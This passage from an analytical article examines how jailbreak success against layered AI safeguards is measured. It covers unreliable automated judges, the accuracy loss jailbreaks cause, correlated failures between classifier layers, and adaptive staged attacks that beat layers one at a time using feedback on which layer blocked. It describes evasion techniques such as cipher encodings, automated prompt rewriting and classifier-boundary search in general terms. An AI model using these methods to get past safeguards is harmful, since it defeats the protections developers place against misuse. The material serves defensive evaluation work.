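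The weighted rate measures average severity, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 52.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. It also counts three hints as equal to one full answer, when three hints might be useless to an attacker.

A more serious doubt concerns the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the three models under test. It agreed with manual labels on 91 of 100 answers. But the researchers told it only the category of harm, not the original request, so that the request's apparent severity would not bias it. Without the request, a judge can't reliably tell whether an answer supplies most of what was asked for. One of the paper's examples starts from a request for a fake news article about a political candidate. The judge rated the answer as full compliance, but the excerpt contains an outline for detecting misinformation campaigns and no article. The outline might help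 a propagandist a little, but full compliance is too high a rating for it. If many ratings are like this, the weighted rate is too high.

The study is also weaker evidence about layers than its framework suggests. Prompts aimed at the two output checkpoints had the highest weighted scores, between 51 and 87 per cent depending on the model and the checkpoint, and Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that output defences are the weakest. But they worked from outside the systems and inferred which checkpoint had failed from the design of the prompt. The prompts aimed at the output also gave the request a respectable purpose, which can get it past the input checks. So the high scores don't show that an output filter failed, or even that one was present. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju leave it to future work to test whether a separate classifier would have caught these answers.

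The researchers also repeated some tests ten times to check whether the scores were stable. Of 309 combinations of prompt, technique and model, 49 per cent got the same level every time and another 43 per cent varied by one level. The researchers consider this stable enough to test each prompt only once. That is probably true for average scores, but one level can be the difference between getting most of an answer and getting all of it, and a real attacker can try ten times and keep the best result.

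### Who judges the answers

Results from automated judges differ enough to change conclusions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a jailbreak's success rate, as scored by a rule-based judge, was 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet, which reversed the order of the two models.

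Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled, about 45 per cent of them as harmful. Gao's accuracy figures imply that the four judges would have reported success rates of roughly 3, 8, 36 and 53 per cent. The three lowest rates come from small general-purpose models with an untuned prompt, so stronger judges would probably do better. Adding one sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer made the same three models reverse a correct verdict in 39 to 88 per cent of cases. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found answers that refuse and then help anyway among their partial leaks, and judges like these would record many of them as successful defences.

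Automated judges also flag harmless answers as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22 per cent (the printed percentages appear to be swapped). This is partly because some attacks generate thousands of variants and keep whichever answer a judge rates as most harmful, which selects for the judge's errors as well as the model's. On these difficult answers, the four judges the researchers tested did only slightly better than chance on average.

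A tester can correct for known errors. *Precision* is the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right, and *recall* is the share of truly harmful answers that it finds. The true success rate is then

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. That is enough if the judge finds nearly every successful attack, but it makes the estimate less accurate if the judge misses many. A judge with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.174, like one of Gao's, might report 10 per cent when the true rate was about 54 per cent. Any correction depends on accurate human labels from similar attacks on similar models, because precision and recall can both change when the attacks do.

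### The jailbreak tax

Even a perfect judge of compliance wouldn't show whether an answer was correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, asked how much a jailbreak damages the answer it obtains. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they used questions with known answers in mathematics and biology, and made models treat them as forbidden. They did this with standing instructions to refuse the subject, with further training, or by rewording sums so that they appeared to be about bombs or drugs. They then applied eight jailbreaks and measured the loss of accuracy:

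$$\text{tax} = \frac{U_{\text{base}} - U_{\text{jail}}}{U_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $U_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse, and $U_{\text{jail}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered under the jailbreak. Leaving out refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from how often the jailbreak works.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent. One of the highest came from an attack that used a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt until the target complied. It cut the accuracy of a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on school mathematics from about 94 per cent to about 8, a tax of 91 per cent. Filling the prompt with examples of a model complying reduced accuracy very little. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy, so the success rate can't be used to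 estimate the tax.

They also found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger Anthropic models lost less. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of science questions, mostly in biology, tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7 per cent.

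The two findings may be compatible, because the studies relied on different kinds of attack. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues found that the weaker models often failed because they could not decode the question. A more capable model can overcome that, but it can't recover something essential that was lost when an attack rewrote the question. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but it may not always have complied.

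Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, which would benefit if jailbreaks made a model's answers worse. They recommend that developers not rely on this effect when arguing that a model is safe to release, and their advice is more credible because it goes against their employer's interest. Jailbreaks still reduced performance, though, especially on questions that needed more reasoning. A preliminary test on a longer task, using a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, found a loss of 40 per cent. All the questions were harmless stand-ins, so the loss on a real weapons question could be larger or smaller.

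It is best to treat the tax as luck when classifying defeats. It can turn what would have been a complete defeat into an empty jailbreak, but no developer designed it or can maintain it, and on this evidence it shrinks as models improve.

### Bare models and deployed systems

Zhu and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks against the classifiers Anthropic was using, with 25 harmful biology prompts on three models. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. Some elaborate ciphers got past it in 52 to 92 per cent of attempts, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that searches for text that, placed before a request, makes a classifier let it through, succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent of attempts and reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. A test on the model without the classifier would have shown that many of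 the 28 jailbreaks preserve the model's abilities, but not that only a few of those also evade the classifier.

Success against the classifier alone is also incomplete evidence. The evasion rate counts every exchange the classifier didn't block, which can include refusals and nonsense that it isn't meant to block. A claim of complete defeat needs one attempt in which a single prompt got past every layer of the running service and produced a correct answer.

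### A record for every attempt

To support such a claim, a tester needs to record each layer separately as *held*, *missed*, *not reached* or *not visible*. Outside testers will often have to use *not visible*, but they can sometimes tell which layer acted. When a request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer interface ends in a refusal, Anthropic returns a field that identifies the classifier responsible, if there was one, so testers can distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. The tester should also save everything the model read, because Anthropic's checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, and the text that triggered a block may not be in the prompt.

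The example in the table is the disguised request for ransomware that an output classifier cut off after a few lines.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model and version, date, type of account, safeguards switched on | Public version, ordinary account, all safeguards on |
| Attempt | Original request, attack family, number of tries so far, related conversations | Ransomware, disguised wording, 14th try, none related |
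| Input classifier | One of the four values | Missed |
| Refusal training | One of the four values, and the wording of any refusal | Missed |
| Output classifier | One of the four values, and how much text the user had already received | Held, after six lines |
| Answering model | The name on the label, for every reply | The model under test, no fallback |
| Content | Level on a stated scale, who judged it, and a separate check of whether it works | Level 1, human expert, does not run |
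| Monitoring | One of the four values, and the time of any warning or ban | Not visible, no action after 30 days |
| Outcome | Complete defeat, partial defeat, empty jailbreak or no defeat, and what the attacker still has | Partial defeat, six lines of unusable code |

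## When the surviving layers are real reassurance

A developer who concludes from that record that the system is safe, because the third layer held after two failed, is assuming that the layers fail on different inputs. If the output classifier tends to miss the same requests as the input classifier and the refusal training, it stopped this one by luck, and another disguised request may well get past all three. The developer can expect it to hold again if it tends to miss different requests, but a single incident doesn't show which is the case.

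Engineers have studied this question for decades, because aircraft, reactors and hospitals also rely on several imperfect defences.

### The Swiss cheese picture

The best-known image of layered safety comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes each barrier between a hazard and a victim as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that open and close at random. Harm occurs when the holes in all the slices happen to line up. If the holes really are random, each extra slice makes this less likely, and the system is working normally when one slice fails and the next holds.

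The holes in AI safeguards are less random than that. A prompt that gets past a classifier today will usually get past it tomorrow, and attackers look for places where the holes line up. Reason's theory also allows for holes with a common cause. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that he distinguished active failures, which are the errors and violations of front-line workers, from latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed design. A latent failure can put a hole in the same place in several slices. If a developer's written rules leave out a dangerous kind of request, every classifier trained from those rules will probably let it through.

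### Difficulty and covariance

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. In their calculations, they assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee independent failures, even if the teams never communicate.

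Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for a task that would fail on input $x$. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, each with probability $\theta(x)$. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, and averaging over all of them gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

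The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic task the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Hardware parts mostly fail through wear, so two identical pumps wear out at different times, but two identical programs fail on exactly the same inputs.

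Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too. Their invented example has five inputs, one of which makes up 99 per cent of use and never causes a failure. An average program fails 0.58 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003 per cent of the time, but the correct figure is 0.37 per cent, roughly 110 times higher.

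Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own hard inputs. The same mathematics applies to two safeguard layers. If $m_A(x)$ and $m_B(x)$ are the chances that layers A and B miss attack $x$, and a bar marks the average over all attacks,

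$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar m_A\,\bar m_B + \mathrm{Cov}(m_A, m_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for one layer to stop are also hard for the other, and negative if each layer is strong where the other is weak. When it is negative, the two layers together stop more attacks than independence predicts, although Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this for a real system in advance.

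Suppose attackers use four attack families equally often. Layer A misses 2 per cent of attacks from three of the families and 90 per cent from the fourth. Layer B is also weak against one family, which may or may not be the same one.

| Attack family | Layer A misses | Layer B misses, same weakness | Layer B misses, different weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| Second | 2% | 2% | 2% |
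| Third | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Fourth | 90% | 90% | 2% |
| Average | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Each layer misses 24 per cent on average in every case, so independence would predict that both miss $0.24^2 = 5.8\%$ of attacks. If the layers share a weakness, the actual figure is

$$\frac{3\times 0.02^2 + 0.9^2}{4} = 20.3\%,$$

and if their weaknesses differ, it is

$$\frac{2\times(0.9\times 0.02) + 2\times 0.02^2}{4} = 0.92\%.$$

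The covariance is about +14.5 percentage points in the first case and −4.8 in the second. (The calculation treats all the attacks in a family as equally hard. Real families vary internally, which would usually add some further overlap.)

The difference is even larger among attacks that layer A has missed. Dividing by A's 24 per cent miss rate shows that B misses 84.5 per cent of these attacks if the two layers share a weakness, and 3.8 per cent if they don't. About 94 per cent of the attacks that A misses come from the fourth family, so B's usefulness depends almost entirely on how it handles that family rather than on its average over all four.

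After a jailbreak beats one layer, the quantity to measure is therefore how often the remaining layers fail *given that this one failed*. This rate cannot be calculated from each layer's average miss rate alone.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference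 program that had been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst got 99 per cent of cases right. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases, a figure implied by the paper's test statistic. This happened on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

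Some pairs overlapped far more than that. Version 8 failed on 323 of the million cases, and version 20 failed on all of those too, although it failed on only 936 cases overall. If their failures had been independent, we would expect less than one joint failure. Version 20 would therefore have given no protection as a backup to version 8, despite its overall success rate of 99.9 per cent. Version 8 would have been a better backup to version 20, because it failed on only 35 per cent of the cases that version 20 failed on. How well one layer backs up another can therefore depend on which of them fails first.

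These two programs came from different universities, and the common faults the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both. Shared misunderstandings caused them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as if it is zero. About half of all faults involved two or more programs.

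Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend beyond their one small program. It also doesn't show that redundancy is useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions, deciding by majority vote, were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions. Dependent layers can still be worth having, but multiplying their individual miss rates doesn't give a reliable combined miss rate.

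### Jailbreaks against content filters

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some of the relevant evidence on AI safeguards in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They collected 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They then applied ten published jailbreak techniques to seven models (five small open models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and checked whether six filters would have caught the attempts.

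Two of the filters, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard, look for harmful content. Two others, PromptGuard and InjecGuard, look for signs that a prompt is an attack. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and examines how a model's parameters would change if it were trained on both together. For the last filter, the researchers asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to judge the text. GradSafe checks only prompts, but the researchers applied the other filters to answers as well.

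Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies of unfiltered models may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. This is right, since those studies measured only the model. They also conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every technique. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because PromptGuard flagged all the harmless requests too, and including a filter that flags everything guarantees that at least one filter catches any attack.

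The results for o3 are better support. No technique got more than 9 per cent of its attempts past it on any model. But o3 also flagged 14 per cent of the harmless requests and took about seven seconds per sample, which would be slow for a live service. A developer also can't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack, so it would have to run several. Without PromptGuard, the other five would together have flagged between 14 and 43 per cent of the harmless requests, depending on how far their errors overlap. (The harmless requests were deliberately difficult, such as one for a history of bomb technology, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be much lower.)

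To find out which filters complement each other, a developer would need to know how often two of them miss the same prompt. Xin and colleagues scored each filter separately, but some of their miss rates are so extreme that they nearly settle the question. One technique, CodeChameleon, encodes the request and presents it as a programming task. Another, AdvPrompter, uses a specially trained model to add natural-sounding text to the request. Against the open model Mistral-7B, three of the filters missed these shares of the prompts:

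| Technique | GradSafe | OpenAI's filter | InjecGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | 8% | 33% | 78% |

If attackers used the two techniques equally often, GradSafe would miss 54 per cent of prompts. Of the prompts it missed, OpenAI's filter would also miss 90 to 97 per cent and InjecGuard at most 7 per cent, depending on how the misses on AdvPrompter overlap. GradSafe and OpenAI's filter presumably both rely on recognising a request's subject, which the encoding hides. InjecGuard detects the form of an attack, so encoding may make a prompt easier for it to catch, while natural wording makes one harder to catch. The contrast would be smaller across all ten techniques, because these two separate the filters unusually well.

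The study also gives direct evidence of overlap between an input check and an output check, because the researchers counted the attempts that got past the same filter at both stages. The clearest case is TAP, an automated technique in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt for another. TAP obtained harmful answers from three of the open models in 88 to 98 per cent of attempts, as judged by GPT-4, so the output check nearly always had a harmful answer to detect.

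| Filter at both ends | Model | Input check missed | Output check missed | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mistral | 29% | 66% | 19% | 28% |
| OpenAI | Qwen | 29% | 62% | 18% | 28% |
| OpenAI | Vicuna | 36% | 64% | 23% | 34% |
| LlamaGuard | Mistral | 13% | 31% | 4% | 8% |
| LlamaGuard | Qwen | 17% | 20% | 3% | 9% |
| LlamaGuard | Vicuna | 16% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

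With OpenAI's filter on Mistral, the output check caught about a third of all attempts but almost none of those that the input check had missed. Adding it reduced the overall miss rate by only one percentage point. LlamaGuard's output check was more useful, but both checks still missed the same attempt at least twice as often as they would have if their misses were independent.

One likely reason is the filter's definition of harm. OpenAI's filter missed 23 per cent of the harmful requests even when they were undisguised, so some of them probably fall outside the categories it covers. A second check with the same definition would let the same subjects through. LlamaGuard missed only 4 per cent of the undisguised requests, which may be why its second check added more. Such a gap in the definition is a latent failure of the kind Reason described, and a better detector of disguises would not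 fix it.

Xin and colleagues also suggest that refusal training and filters overlap, but their evidence is thin. Meta's Llama models were harder to jailbreak than the others, and more of the attempts on them got past the filters. The researchers infer that the attacks that succeeded on Llama were stealthier. But their count includes attempts that the model refused, which give an output filter nothing to catch. OpenAI's filter, for example, missed 64 per cent of all CodeChameleon attempts on Mistral, but only 31 per cent of those that produced a harmful answer.

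### What makes layers differ

Giving layers different text to read helps, but it isn't enough. In the TAP results, although the prompt and the answer were different texts, the misses still overlapped because the same filter judged both. Littlewood and colleagues similarly argue that using different sensors in safety systems makes the physical parts less likely to fail together, but doesn't guarantee that the software behind them contains different mistakes.

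Layers that judge text in different ways are more likely to make different errors. This can justify adding a layer that looks poor by itself. In the four-family example, suppose a developer added a filter that catches 98 per cent of attacks from the fourth family and nothing else. Its average miss rate would be 75.5 per cent, three times that of layer A. Yet A and the narrow filter would miss only about 2 per cent of attacks, while A and a second layer that shares A's weakness would miss 20.3 per cent.

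InjecGuard may be a real example. It missed more than half of the undisguised harmful requests in Xin and colleagues' study, so a developer who ranked the six filters by accuracy would drop it. On the CodeChameleon prompts, though, it would have been far more useful than a second filter of GradSafe's kind. The study doesn't show whether InjecGuard would be practical, because the harmless requests were in plain language and it might flag ordinary programming tasks that resemble the attack too.

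Shared origins are harder to see than shared methods. Anthropic's 2025 input and output classifiers learned from examples generated from a single constitution, so a category missing from the constitution would be missing from both classifiers' training data. The probe in its 2026 design reads the activations of the model it protects, so a jailbreak that changes how the model represents a request could plausibly get past both the probe and the model's refusal training. Two classifiers built on the same base model might fail to interpret the same rare language or cipher. The students' shared misunderstandings of geometry suggest that keeping teams apart doesn't remove this problem if everyone has learned from similar material. A developer has to test how much it matters for a particular pair of safeguards.

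Identity checks and account enforcement probably share the fewest weaknesses with the classifiers, because they depend on different facts. Encoding a request, for example, doesn't make a false identity more convincing. Monitoring falls in between, because it may miss some of the same attacks if it relies on a classifier to find suspicious conversations.

Making layers deliberately different has drawbacks. Airbus used separately developed software on several of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. AI developers face a similar choice. A monitoring team that never sees the classifier team's data may avoid repeating that team's mistakes, but it will learn about new attacks more slowly.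 A different layer can also be worse, and if it misses enough attacks of every kind, the developer would do better with two similar layers of higher quality.

### Measuring the overlap

A developer can estimate the overlap by collecting attacks that have beaten one layer, running them against the remaining layers, and counting how many get through. The remaining layers have to run even on requests the first layer would have blocked, because normal logs don't show how a later layer would have handled a request that never reached it. For the same reason, the test needs layers that can act separately, unlike the two stages of an escalation arrangement.

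The original save is some evidence that the layers have different weaknesses. In the four-family example, layer B stops 96 per cent of the attacks that A misses if their weaknesses differ, and 15.5 per cent if they are the same. A save is therefore about six times as likely if the weaknesses differ. But the example compares two extremes. If the alternative is a layer that stops 60 per cent of what A misses, a save is only 1.6 times as likely with different weaknesses.

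Stronger evidence takes a manageable number of tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that a failure rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000. A developer asking whether its other layers usually hold after one has failed can accept a much looser limit. By the same calculation, if those layers stop 90 attacks in a row that beat the first layer, the developer can be 99 per cent confident that they miss no more than 5 per cent of such attacks.

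The 90 attacks have to be representative of those that beat the first layer, and their results have to be independent. Ninety rewordings of one technique would mainly test the layers against one family of attacks. A developer should also report the result for each family, because an average hides the family that most often gets past both layers. If attackers in the four-family example all used that family, 81 per cent of their attacks would get past both layers when the layers share a weakness, compared with 1.8 per cent when they don't.

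## Whether a partial defeat is a step towards a complete one

A developer who tests with a fixed set of attacks learns how well the remaining layers stop attacks that weren't designed to beat them. But an adaptive attacker designs each attempt around whatever stopped the last one. A partial defeat may be progress for them, because they can keep the prompt that got past the input classifier and then work on getting past the output classifier.

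### The pessimistic argument

If attackers can beat layers one at a time, several layers give much less protection than their combined miss rate suggests. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The attacker can learn which layer blocked a failed attempt.
2. The attacker can work on each layer separately.
3. Whatever beats one layer still works when the attacker combines it with whatever beats another.
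4. The attacker can afford the attempts.

Suppose a system has two layers, one attempt in 1,000 gets past each, and the two fail independently. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked has to beat both layers at once, which takes on average

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

tries. An attacker who can see that an attempt got past one layer can keep the part that worked and vary the rest. Each layer then takes about 1,000 tries, and the two together take

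$$1{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 2{,}000.$$

The number of tries a joint search needs is the product of the tries needed for each layer, while a separate search needs only their sum. Adding a third layer that also takes 1,000 tries to beat would raise the joint search to a billion tries, but the separate search to only 3,000.

Real layers are rarely equally hard to beat, which reduces the advantage of attacking them separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of large developers, found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that the main model's refusals were much easier to beat than the classifiers around it. If one attempt in 10 beats the refusal training and one in 1,000 beats the classifier, a joint search takes 10,000 tries and a separate search takes 1,010, of which 1,000 are spent on the classifier. The advantage of working separately is then about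 tenfold instead of five-hundredfold.

### Adaptive attackers since 2017

Image-recognition researchers met this problem first. An attacker could make a program misidentify a picture by altering it slightly, and researchers had proposed many defences, most of them weak. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether several weak defences would make a strong one. They tried two combinations whose designers had chosen the parts to compensate for each other's weaknesses, and a third that they assembled themselves from three unrelated detectors. Attackers who knew about the defences beat all three with small changes to the pictures.

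One of the combinations compared the program's output for a picture with its outputs for two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed detail. Its designers had reported 99.74 per cent accuracy in detecting altered pictures of handwritten digits, against attackers who took no account of the defence. Warren He and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to alter a digit to fool the program with each part in place separately. The average was 1.38 on their scale with no defence, 3.86 with the strictest limit on colours and 1.29 with a typical smoothing filter, so the smoothing added no protection. The full combination was not much stronger than the colour limit alone.

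The attackers in that study had complete access to the program, so they could adjust each attempt according to how close the last one had come. This feedback lets an attacker search for something that beats every part at once in far fewer than a million guesses. He and colleagues also found that pictures made to beat one defence often beat others, another case of shared weaknesses. A later paper on image recognition, *ATHENA* (2020), accepted that two or three weak defences would struggle to cover every type of attack, but argued that a large and varied collection could.

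Many developers of defences for language models tested them only on fixed lists of old jailbreaks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. The methods included automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In a subset of cases used to compare the two, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

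Four of the 12 defences were filters that a developer might add as a layer. The automated attack beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent. Nasr and colleagues add that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but they consider filters worth having because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

These results are strong evidence against trusting a low success rate from fixed attacks, but weaker evidence about how hard it would be for a paying customer to beat a commercial system. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. In the filter tests, the automated attacker also saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial provider has no reason to reveal. Those tests mostly covered instructions hidden in material that a model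 reads, where the user is the victim, rather than jailbreaks.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers give human testers the details of every defence in the system, and that researchers try to break their own defences before publishing them. They think that even then, a test can at best fail to show that the defence is broken. Not everyone has followed this advice. *AlcaTRAz*, which presents a prompt-rewriting defence tested only with fixed attacks, explicitly disclaims robustness against an attacker who knows the rule the defence uses.

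### FAR.AI's staged attack

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the pessimistic argument directly. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack that targeted the layers in stages beat an open research pipeline 71 per cent of the time on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse, while conventional attacks never did.

They draw three main recommendations for defenders:

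- Make every refusal look the same, with the same format and response time, so that an attacker can't tell which component blocked the request.
- Keep the models that serve as filters strictly separate from any publicly available model.
- Test the whole system with attacks designed to get through several layers, because conventional attacks had made this pipeline look perfect on the most dangerous requests.

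### Hiding which layer blocked

McKenzie and colleagues say that knowing which layer had blocked an attempt was critical to their result, and that some commercial systems reveal this. Giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks a request therefore looks like an easy improvement, but it would also deny honest customers that information.

When one of Anthropic's classifiers refuses a request, the response identifies the classifier as the cause. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that customers' software can use this information to retry the request on another model automatically. An attacker with a dangerous request gets the same useful information as a biologist with a harmless one.

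A refusal that arrives partway through an answer, rather than before any output, also suggests that the answer triggered it. To hide this, a service would have to withhold each answer until it had checked all of it. It would also have to make the model's own refusals, whose wording varies, indistinguishable from a classifier's block.

It isn't clear how much secrecy would help. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested, runs the model a second time with a hidden task to check whether it is following someone else's instructions. Their automated attack beat MELON 76 per cent of the time when it had no information about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent when it had full information. UK AISI's automated technique beat classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI when the only feedback was whether the classifier had blocked each input. Secrecy makes the attacker's search longer,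 so it helps most when something else limits the number of attempts.

### Working on one layer at a time

An attacker who has a copy of a filter doesn't need any feedback from the live service. They can practise on the copy for as long as they like, and the developer never sees the failed attempts. If a developer uses a freely downloadable model as its output filter, any attacker can get a copy. This is why FAR.AI advises keeping filters separate from public models.

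Keeping the components private doesn't remove the danger entirely. In the peer-reviewed version of *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report a 33 per cent success rate when they developed the attack on one pipeline and used it on another they could not access. That is less than half the rate they achieved with feedback, but a system that answers a third of an attacker's requests about weapons is not safe. The rate would presumably be lower against a commercial system that had less in common with the pipeline used to develop the attack.

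A developer can also design the layers so that they are harder to beat one at a time. Anthropic originally used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer, so an attacker could work on getting past each separately. The exchange classifier that replaced them reads the prompt and the answer together, so a prompt that tells the model to disguise its answer now helps the classifier detect it.

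Replacing two classifiers with one roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious holes, although under the pessimistic argument, having fewer layers should have made the system weaker. The improvement was still far smaller than five-hundredfold. Either the testers could still make progress in stages, or a skilled person finds a joint solution much more easily than random guessing would.

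### Whether the parts still work together

A phrase that gets a prompt past a classifier may also confuse the model, and disguising the answer may take up so much of the model's capacity that the answer is wrong. FAR.AI's staged attack shows some sign of this, since it did worse than the best conventional attack when the model had no filters.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks on the original classifiers reduced the accuracy of a model's answers. Both attacks scattered the request through other material and disguised the answer. The researchers used them to ask Claude Opus 4 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent without the attacks to 49 per cent under one and 32.3 per cent under the other. The lower score is only a little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four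 options.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that an attacker who gets past all the layers could still get a useful answer, although a developer might conclude that the answer would be useless. One of the two attacks reduces the model's accuracy much less than the other, so attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less. Later work by Zhu and colleagues supports this, since they found a way past the classifier that barely reduced the model's accuracy.

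The attacker needs only one combination that works. If nine combinations in ten ruin the answer, an attacker in the example with two equal layers would need about 20,000 tries instead of 2,000, even when starting from scratch after each failure. That is still a fiftieth of the million tries that a joint search takes. Interference between the parts protects the system well only if nearly every combination fails.

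OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case involving ordinary software flaws. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user. CAISI first thought that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer that the agent was using in that session. A developer that had dismissed the flaws because the other protections held would have remained vulnerable to this attack. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

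### How bans affect the search

Two thousand tries, or even a million, need not cost much. UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries and cost roughly $330. Anthropic now charges customers for some requests that its classifiers refuse, including those about biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output, because it charges only in categories where false positives are rare. Refused requests also count towards each customer's rate limit.

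Bans are potentially a much bigger obstacle. Suppose that monitoring flags half of all failed attempts and that ten flags close an account. Since almost every attempt fails, an account lasts for about 20 tries. In general, if monitoring flags a share $q$ of attempts and $b$ flags close an account, a search of $N$ tries needs about

$$\frac{N \times q}{b}$$

accounts. With ten flags per account, the need for accounts changes greatly with the quality of the monitoring:

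| Share of attempts flagged | Tries per account | Accounts for a separate search (2,000 tries) | Accounts for a joint search (1,000,000 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 1 | 500 |

Needing one hundred accounts might well stop a lone attacker, particularly if each requires a different phone number or payment card, but it wouldn't stop a well-resourced organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. According to The Hacker News (2026), which quotes Anthropic, the companies went through resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

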